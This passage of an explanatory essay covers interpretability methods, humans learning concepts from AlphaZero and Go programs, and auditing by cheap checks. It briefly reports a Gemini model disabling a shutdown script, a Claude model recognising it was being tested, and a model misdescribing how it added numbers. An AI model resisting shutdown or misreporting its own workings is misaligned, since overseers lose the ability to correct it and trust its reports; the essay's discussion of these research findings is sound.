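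There is little evidence for this. Carter mentions that some AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, stopped writing to each other in English, but he accepts that their posts were closer to junk than to science. Today's research systems learn largely from human writing, and people choose most of the problems and judge the answers. The mathematicians' quarrel involving OpenAI is mostly about bad explanations, errors and quantity. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called it overwhelming. That fits another of Carter's fears, that useful discoveries will be lost among more results than anyone can sort through.

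Carter also claims that people can't use a discovery they can't interpret. This is too strong if it means they must know the mechanism, as metformin shows. It is more plausible if it means they must understand what the discovery is supposed to do and when. Suppose an AI system finds a pattern in 400 blood measurements that identifies patients who will benefit from a drug, and a trial confirms that these patients live longer. A hospital can use the system even if nobody can describe the pattern. But if the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment or starts treating younger patients, its doctors won't know whether the pattern still works, because nobody can say what it depends on.

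They could run another trial, which might take years, and repeat it after every important change. Carter proposes building AI systems to explain discoveries instead of making them, and public archives where researchers can question AI-generated results. For the hospital, a good explanation would include the conditions under which the pattern holds. That would be possible only if the pattern corresponds to a concept people already have or could learn.

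## Finding out which concepts a neural network uses

To find out what a pattern in 400 blood measurements depends on, someone has to look inside the network that found it. Engineers can easily print the numbers it computes, called activations, but working out what they mean is much harder. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company's researchers don't understand how their models do most of what they do.

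A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps to solve new cases, such as "French" or "ends in 5". A neuron, a unit that computes one activation, typically responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks have more concepts than neurons. A network can still distinguish concepts by giving each one its own direction, a particular mixture of activations. Researchers therefore look for these directions, called concept vectors, instead of studying neurons one by one. With two neurons, for example, a rise in one could mean "French", a rise in the other "cooking", and an equal rise in both "music". This works only if few concepts are active at once, because a French recipe could raise both neurons equally and look the same as music.

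### Searching for a concept that already has a name

A probe is a small program trained to predict a known concept from activations. To build one for French, researchers run French and English texts through a network, record the activations and label each text with its language. Suppose two activations average 3 and 1 for the French texts, and 1 and 3 for the English ones. Subtracting the English averages from the French ones gives the probe's direction, (2, −2). To score a new text, the probe multiplies the first activation by 2 and the second by −2, then adds the results. The French average scores 4 and the English average −4, so a positive score means French. A text with activations of 4 and 1 scores 6, so the probe classifies it as French.

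Researchers then test the probe on texts that were not used to train it. Even an accurate probe can mislead them. If all the French texts in the sample were recipes, the probe may have learned to detect cooking instead of French. It may also detect information that the network contains but never uses. It can find only concepts that somebody has already named and collected examples of, so it would not reveal an unfamiliar concept behind the blood measurements.

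### Finding directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns directions without being told what to look for. It rewrites each set of activations *x* as a short sum of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each of length 1, in amounts *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative. Training adjusts the directions and the amounts, over a very large number of examples, to make this total as small as possible:

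|*x* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the sum leaves out. The rest is a penalty on the amounts, and *λ* sets its strength. Some versions limit the number of active directions instead.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), *λ* is 0.1, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using 3 of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1) reproduces the activations exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Using 5 of (0.6, 0.8) is also exact, and the penalty is only 0.5. Using 4.95 of (0.6, 0.8) gives a slightly lower total of 0.4975, from an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495. The penalty therefore favors describing the activations with one direction instead of two, but it also makes the reconstruction slightly too small.

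People, or another language model, then read the texts in which a direction is most active and label the direction. If nearly all of these texts are in French, they call it "French".

The resulting list depends partly on the autoencoder. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 directions on the same part of the same language model, using the same data but different random starting points. Only about 30 per cent of the directions matched. The others may still describe something real, since there may be more than one valid way to divide what the network represents into concepts, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat one autoencoder's list as the network's own.

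In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that, contrary to its hopes, probes built from a few of these directions mostly did not handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than ordinary probes did. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends collecting examples and building a probe when researchers already know what they want to find.

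### Changing a direction to see what it does

Neither method shows that a network uses a direction to produce its answer. To test this, researchers change the direction while the network is running and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied which concepts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses, with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that had 30 million directions. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". To test whether it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or had memorised the whole connection, the researchers suppressed directions that seemed to stand for Texas and activated others that seemed to stand for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas directions also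 weakened the Texas ones but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. This is good evidence that the model took the intermediate step, though the researchers also found signs that it used a shortcut at the same time.

The test is more convincing when researchers label the directions before they see the effects, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Large changes to the directions' strength make it less convincing, because they may put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym directions to six times their normal strength.

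### How a model added 36 and 59

Schoolchildren add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead used two processes at once. One used directions for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to estimate the total as roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, as if looking it up in a memorised table. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is the correct answer, 95.

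The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a correct method but not the one they had traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, and learned to add through a separate process, the adjustment of its weights during training. Examining a network is therefore a more reliable way to find out how it works than asking it.

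The direction for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no sums. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" direction with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The direction fits the definition of a concept well because the model reuses it in new cases.

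### How much remains unread

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even in those cases they think they found only a small fraction of what the model did. The method doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. It also works on a simplified copy of the model, and makes up the difference between the copy and the original with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, the largest copy of a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time without such corrections.

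The usual scores for reconstruction can make it look better than it is. A common one compares the damage done by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's version to the damage done by deleting them. Scores above 90 per cent are easy to reach because deleting the activations does enormous damage, a point discussed in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Suppose a model's average error is 2.0 normally, 10 with the activations deleted and 2.5 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 7.5 of the 8 points, or 94 per cent. But under the earlier scaling law, with *b* at 0.05, a model with an error of 2.5 needs only about one-eighty-seventh of the computing power of a model with an error of 2.0. The autoencoder would have left out most of what the model gained from the extra training. Losses in real models can also be large. In 2024, OpenAI tested an autoencoder with 16 million directions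 on GPT-4, and found that with the reconstruction the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Labels can also be wrong, fitting the examples they were based on but failing on new ones. A direction that is active for many words beginning with S may be labeled "begins with S" yet be inactive for "short", because the autoencoder has another direction for that word and the penalty discourages using both. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting directions scored similarly to those from trained networks on an automatic test of how well labels fit. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a direction matters to the network.

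### The part that can be put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoided the labelling problem by starting from words. For each word or piece of a word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the model's tendency to produce it, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the result over a thousand texts so that it would reflect the model's general behaviour rather than one text. This gave them one direction per word at each layer, or stage of the network's processing. To interpret a new set of activations, they listed the words whose directions matched it best.

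The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they gave it "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer for 70 per cent of 50 similar questions. Swaps were less reliable in a broader test, where the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

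At any moment about 25 of these word directions were noticeably active in the middle layers, and together they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. To find out whether this small part mattered, Gurnee and colleagues used ordinary probes to find directions for intermediate concepts such as "spider", then split each into a part made of word directions and a remainder. In 90 two-step questions, swapping the word part changed the answer as predicted 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers held the word part fixed.

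Some tasks did not depend on the word directions. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the active words whatever it had to do next. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have detected Spanish in every case, so it could not have shown which tasks used that direction.

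The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each point in the text. In the most severe version, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but it could still classify the mood of a text or answer multiple-choice questions about facts. It did better on school mathematics when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the intermediate results were then on the page, as they are when a person does long multiplication on paper.

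These results suggest that only a small part of the network's activity can be put into words, but that the network relies on this part to report what it has worked out and to reason in several steps. They do not show that the other nine-tenths cannot be put into words, because variation in the activations is a poor measure of how much information they carry, and the method can find only concepts that have a one-word name in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept that takes a sentence to describe might not appear at all. The method also lists words without the relations between them, and Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some of the lists.

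The list can also show a result without showing how the model got it. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order. The list didn't show how the model added 4 and 17, which may have involved rough estimates and last digits.

Anthropic employs the researchers and makes the models, so outside checks matter. It invited several experts to comment, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) published the comments alongside the paper. One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor. He repeated the core findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and considers the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. He is less sure about the finer details, and expects the method to miss some concepts and detect others that are not there. The neuroscientists Dehaene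 and Naccache point out that people also invent explanations for their own behaviour, and compare this with the model's account of how it does addition.

### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers disagree about the goal of this work. Some want to reverse-engineer networks completely, so that they can say what every part does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called the possibility of understanding AI systems before they reach overwhelming power "tantalizing". Nanda once hoped for complete reverse engineering too, but his team gave up on it in 2025.

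The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress mainly by reconstruction error. It later concluded that this measure had taught it little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team now starts with a task that matters, such as explaining a worrying behaviour, and tries the simplest method first. For example, it investigated why Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion over conflicting instructions to finish its work and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations.

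Nanda also gives an example in which activations did help. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how Anthropic stopped a Claude model from recognising that it was taking a test. Subtracting one simple direction worked better than more complicated methods.

Leo Gao replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding makes it much easier to find out what a network is really doing, and that researchers are getting closer to it. They have found simpler and more faithful accounts of how some networks work, partly by training networks with very few connections. But these networks are far smaller than the ones behind chatbots. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that researchers who judge every tool by its score on a task will keep the tools that raise the score and drop those that explain something. Engineers run the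 same risk when they select networks by a benchmark.

A third proposal, in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, is meant to combine the two aims. One program would compress a network's activations into a short list of concepts, and another would use only that list to answer questions about the network's behaviour. Training would reward correct answers, so the score would measure how well the programs predict the network's behaviour, which is part of understanding it.

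How much this dispute matters depends on what people want to do. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), Nanda set the goal of detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a tool has an 80 per cent chance of detecting any one concept, and a harmful plan involves three. If the chances are independent, the tool will detect at least one of them 99 per cent of the time, which is excellent for raising an alarm. But it will detect all three only 51 per cent of the time, so about half the explanations based on it will have a gap. The chances are probably not independent, though. A tool that can find only concepts with one-word names, for example, will always miss the others. Nobody has completely reverse-engineered a large commercial model, so partial tools are the sensible choice for finding particular faults, but they can't show that nothing is left to find.

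### Whether networks use concepts that people lack

If networks learn much the same concepts as people, most of what researchers can't yet read in them should become readable as the tools improve. There is reason to expect this overlap, because networks learn from the same world as people, and language models learn from text in which people have already sorted that world into concepts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 directions they had identified as common to several languages, 20 were active in all three. The model also shared more directions between languages than a smaller model did, so larger models may rely more on general concepts and less on particular words. In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared networks trained separately on images and on text, and found that the more capable the networks were, the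 more closely their measures of which things were similar matched.

But networks can agree with one another and still differ from people. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs in ways that people would barely notice but that made a network put them in the wrong category. They then trained a new network on these photographs, each labelled with that wrong category, so that every label looked like a mistake to a person. The new network still classified about 44 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It must have learned from patterns that people don't see but that do help to tell one kind of object from another. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, also appears to use some concepts that were new to grandmasters.

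The methods are biased towards familiar concepts. People choose what a probe looks for and how to label a direction, and the method of Gurnee and colleagues produces results only in words. Suppose a network draws birds by setting fifty measurements, such as leg length and the curve of the beak, and has no concept of a species. All its herons will have similar measurements, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few directions at once, so it may well find one "heron" direction instead of fifty separate ones. That direction would even pass a causal test, because activating it would set all fifty measurements at once and the network would draw a heron. A researcher would discover the mistake only by thinking to change the beak alone and seeing the network draw a bird that belongs to no species.

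The addition example falls somewhere in between. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" are ordinary concepts, and only the way the model combined them was unfamiliar. A person can learn to add this way in a few minutes and check the result against the method they learned at school.

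## Teaching people concepts that a machine discovered

A concept that people have no word for is harder to pass on than a new way of adding. Someone has to find it in the network, show that it is worth learning, and teach it to a person who doesn't know what to look for. Chess is a good domain for trying this because a program can supply any number of examples and strong players have been writing down what they know for centuries.

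### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes still found many human concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have.

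AlphaZero's network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search then follows some of those moves and the replies to them, settles on a line of play, and leaves a record of worse lines. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if a concept lies behind the chosen plan, some quantity in the network's activations should be higher all along the chosen line than along a worse one, or lower if the plan is to avoid something.

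To find that quantity, they look for a concept vector *v*. If *z*⁺ stands for the activations at some step of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ for those at the same step of a worse line, the vector must satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding that a probe does. Many vectors usually pass, so the method takes the one whose entries add up to the least, ignoring minus signs. This tends to set most entries to zero, which leaves out activations that the plan doesn't depend on.

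Suppose there are only two activations. Along the chosen line they are (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and along a worse line they are (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The chosen line must score at least 1 higher at each step, because otherwise a vector of zeros would pass. The vector (0.5, −0.5) passes, and its entries add up to 1 if signs are ignored. The vector (0.5, 0) also passes, and the method picks it because its entries add up to only 0.5. This vector gives the second activation no weight. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations.

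They compared each chosen line with several worse ones that branched off at different points, to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless vector. They also used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, so the difference between them was something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

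### Two filters

This produces many vectors, some of which describe a single position or an idea that every club player knows. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts that they could teach to a weaker network. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it also separated the chosen line from a worse one. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student to match the finished program's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

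The student learned much more from these examples than from randomly chosen positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty rounds of training on a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to requiring a student that seldom agreed with AlphaZero, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

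The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if, for any given number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

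The novelty filter compares games, not what players know. A grandmaster may fully understand an idea but rarely use it, because good opponents prevent it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept in each stage. In the first stage, they tried to find the best move unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but with no explanation and no name for the concept. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting repeats.

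| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the rise of six percentage points it reports fits 7 of 16. Together the four went from 13 correct answers to 24.

One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to chase it away, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually counted as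 nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn has moved, and would be losing if it were still on its starting square. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare to push a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

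In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the same study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also describe a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. In this case, AlphaZero put space, the room its pieces have to move, ahead of material, the value of the pieces on the board. The researchers suggest that people find such play hard because they have firm beliefs about what matters in a position, little time to think and much less capacity to calculate. But the concept that the other grandmaster learned also conflicted with the habit of counting material, so that habit can't explain the whole difference between the two. With four puzzles before the teaching and four after, luck could explain much of it.

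### How much the grandmasters learned

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about once in 18 attempts. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit the published counts give at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The larger error makes the gain much less certain, though it is still probably not pure luck.

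It is harder to tell what caused the gain. The weaker network was compared with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. They may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have noticed that the answer was usually a move that looked wrong and started searching for such moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. A second group of grandmasters, shown AlphaZero's play on unrelated concepts, would have distinguished the two explanations, but very few players are that strong, and each puzzle took them a long time. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones, since the researchers divided a small number of puzzles at random.

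An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a sensible standard because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but a position can have two equally good moves. A matching answer also doesn't show whether a grandmaster understands why the move works or has only learned which moves AlphaZero tends to choose. The grandmasters' comments help a little. One gave reasons for the queen move, explaining that it stops an enemy knight, protects a pawn and suits a later advance. Outsiders can't check much more, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games and the researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

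Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Its results make it plausible that an expert can learn something from a machine's examples without any explanation, but they don't establish how often this works or how long the learning lasts.

### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Go offers far more data. Players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, with moves that professionals found strange. Shin and colleagues (2023, *PNAS*) examined more than five million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a strong program to estimate how much each move changed a player's chance of winning. After AlphaGo, professionals played better and more often made moves not seen in earlier games. New moves had not been linked to better play in the same way before. *Computers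 and chess masters* reports this link as a sign that the programs led players to strategies nobody had explored.

Professional Go players seem to have learned little when they could only study AlphaGo's games, and to have improved once they could enter their own positions into a program. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when players got a free program based on the same kind of learning as AlphaGo. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Young players gained considerably more than older ones. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) was designed around the difference between studying a program's games and using a program directly. It used 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals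 and the fact that two programs with different learning material appeared one after the other.

Korean Go players doing military service were close to a control group, because they had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. Army life may also have left them less time for Go, but the difference is good evidence that the programs caused at least part of the gain.

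None of this shows that the players understood what they had learned. They could have memorised the openings the program plays most often, which would raise their scores because a similar program scored their play. Even superhuman Go programs have weaknesses, so a move that matches one's choice is not always good. The new moves don't rule out memorisation, since a player may have learned a move from a program before the game even if it appears in no earlier game.

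A change in the middle of the game would be a better clue, because the same position almost never occurs twice there. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fights on different parts of the board depend on one another. They had a program predict who would end up with each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups' prospects changed together. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, players after 2016 kept the fights more interdependent than earlier players did, including in the middlegame, and came close to the level of one strong program.

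This suggests that players have learned to manage several unsettled fights at once, which nobody can memorise. But a memorised opening could also lead to a more complex middlegame, regardless of how much the player understands. The rise began after 2008, when programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo did not start it. Players still make more errors as the fights accumulate through the late middlegame. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play in more complex positions but still find them hard.

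Human players still cannot do most of what the programs can. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has been rated above 3,900, while a successor of AlphaGo reached 5,185. By the rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against that program.

### A strategy that passed from machine to people

To separate memory from understanding, researchers need a task in which remembered answers are useless. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) built such a task for *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of linked points, which was new each time, and each link raised or lowered their score. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each, but people dislike losses and took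 those paths less often than they would have by choosing at random.

Each of the thirty populations had five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations contained only people. In the other fifteen, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had found the best strategy after a few minutes of training on 1,000 networks. From the second generation on, people saw earlier players' scores, chose one player, and watched and copied that player's moves. They then solved networks for the next generation to watch. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

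Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine, and nine of the fifteen populations still had players using the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines were gone. In each generation after the first, about 30 to 50 per cent of the people wrote that they deliberately accepted losses, although nobody had asked them to pass their explanations on. They had to apply the strategy to networks they had never seen, which means that many had learned a rule rather than a list of moves.

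The mixed populations' lead shrank from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the fifth, and the strategy died out in six of them. Still, this study provides much firmer evidence than the chess study, because it had control groups and its score did not depend on agreeing with a machine.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that people will keep a machine's strategy if they would seldom find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it is better. They contrast such strategies with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is far better than people at the task but has not given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Biologists use its predictions without fully understanding how it reaches them, much as doctors prescribe metformin without fully understanding how it works.

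The rule in this experiment fits into one sentence, though. People had the words to describe it but didn't think of it, so the result is a poor guide to concepts that existing words can't express.

### New words for a machine's concepts

Schut and colleagues could not describe the machine's chess concepts well. They called one "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", a description that also fits many human plans. They point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new idea sound like old ones. The strongest parts of chess networks may also be the least familiar to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network, but only 50 to 65 per cent in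 the deeper layers.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose making up new words for human concepts that people want to teach a machine and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word that controls the length of a language model's answers. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. To add a word, researchers give it its own list and adjust those numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until prompts that contain the word produce the kind of answer they want. If the training examples pair the word "plenish" with long answers, a person who later asks for a plenish account of the French Revolution gets a long one. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word that makes a model's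 answers more varied.

These words work as controls, but they name ideas people already have, such as a long answer. Teaching people a concept that only the model has is harder. Researchers could train a word on examples of something a model does that nobody can describe. The model would then respond to the word, but a person would still have to work out what it meant, much as the grandmasters did from their puzzles. A word is most useful after that, because two people who each partly understand the concept can use the word to discuss it and correct each other.

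In a later paper, Hewitt and others asked a model to describe the meaning of such a trained word. They tested each description by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some descriptions worked on the model although a person would have found them unrelated to the concept, so a description can pass this test and still teach a person nothing.

### Learning by conversation

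*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model should do more of the teaching itself. In agentic interpretability, a language model talks with a person over many turns, infers what that person knows, and uses this to help them understand the model better, which a network does not do when researchers probe its activations.

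AlphaZero can't talk, but suppose a language model could explain its play. In the bishop puzzle, the model might ask the grandmaster why they moved the bishop directly, and the grandmaster might answer that the detour seemed to waste time. The model could then show the queen sacrifice twice, once with Black's pawn advanced and once with it at home, so that the grandmaster saw it win in one position and lose in the other. The grandmasters in the study saw AlphaZero's main lines but could not ask about their own moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see the reply, which is roughly what Go professionals could do from 2017.

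*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects, however, that a fluent explanation may have little to do with what the model does. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a clear example. The paper adds that the explanation a person gets depends on the questions they happened to ask, so other people can't easily repeat or compare it.

How much it matters whether an explanation describes the model accurately depends on what the person wants to learn. The model's account of carrying misdescribed how the model adds, but it gave a correct method, and a child who followed it would get the right answers. A grandmaster can likewise test an explanation of a sacrifice by playing it out. But someone who wants to predict how the model will behave needs an accurate account of the model, and a pleasant conversation is weak evidence that an account is accurate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge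 that their approach gives up completeness and is less suitable where the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. They add that it is hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of the method.

### What makes a concept teachable

Longer lines of reasoning are harder to get right. The benefit of the bishop's detour appears within 11 moves, counting both sides, while the line in the puzzle with the queen takes 23. A player who judges each move correctly 95 per cent of the time will get the whole 11-move line right 57 per cent of the time, and the 23-move line 31 per cent. People can shorten a line by learning to recognise a position partway through, as chess players do when they stop calculating because they know the resulting endgame is won. Once someone has seen that accepting early losses for later gains can work, they need hardly any calculation to apply the idea.

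Exceptions make a concept harder to teach when they depend on one another. Suppose ten yes-or-no features of a chess position affect whether a sacrifice works. A player has ten things to learn if each feature separately raises or lowers the chances, but if the effect of each depends on all the others, there are 1,024 combinations, and four puzzles can show at most four of them. A single pawn decides whether AlphaZero's queen sacrifice wins or loses, and other details probably matter too. Teachers usually start with a simple rule that holds most of the time and add exceptions later, but this fails if no such rule exists.

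Learners also need a way to check their answers. In the network game, learners saw their scores immediately, and the Go professionals seem to have improved when they could test their own ideas. Quick checks let learners find exceptions the teacher left out and notice when an explanation is wrong.

These three conditions fit the cases, but nobody has varied them one at a time with real learners. Brinkmann and colleagues varied the difficulty of learning only in a simulation, and the chess study had too few puzzles to compare concepts.

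They do suggest what to expect of the pattern in 400 blood measurements. If the pattern is just three measurements each exceeding some level, a doctor could learn it in an afternoon. If every measurement changes the meaning of the others, a new word for the pattern would let doctors talk about it, but they would still need the machine to apply it. Doctors would also learn slowly, because it may take years to find out whether a patient lived longer.

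## Auditing what one does not understand

Doctors who need a machine to apply a pattern they can't learn will still want to know whether the machine makes mistakes that matter. Some audits can determine this with near certainty. Others depend on a sample of past cases, or on the judgement of someone who may have missed the same fault as the machine.

### Checks that cost less than the work

Checking an entry in a table of square roots by squaring it is easier than finding the root. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a similar shortcut for checking the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a person pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose that *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a program gives their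 product, *C*, as (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number is wrong, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50.

The checker doesn't know this and doesn't want to repeat the multiplication. Instead, the checker tosses a coin twice to choose a vector of zeros and ones, say (1, 1), and does two short calculations:

1. Multiplying *B* by the vector gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8), or (11, 15). Multiplying *A* by that gives (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15), or (41, 93).
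2. Multiplying *C* by the vector gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51), or (41, 94).

If *C* were the true product, the two answers would agree. They differ, so *C* is wrong.

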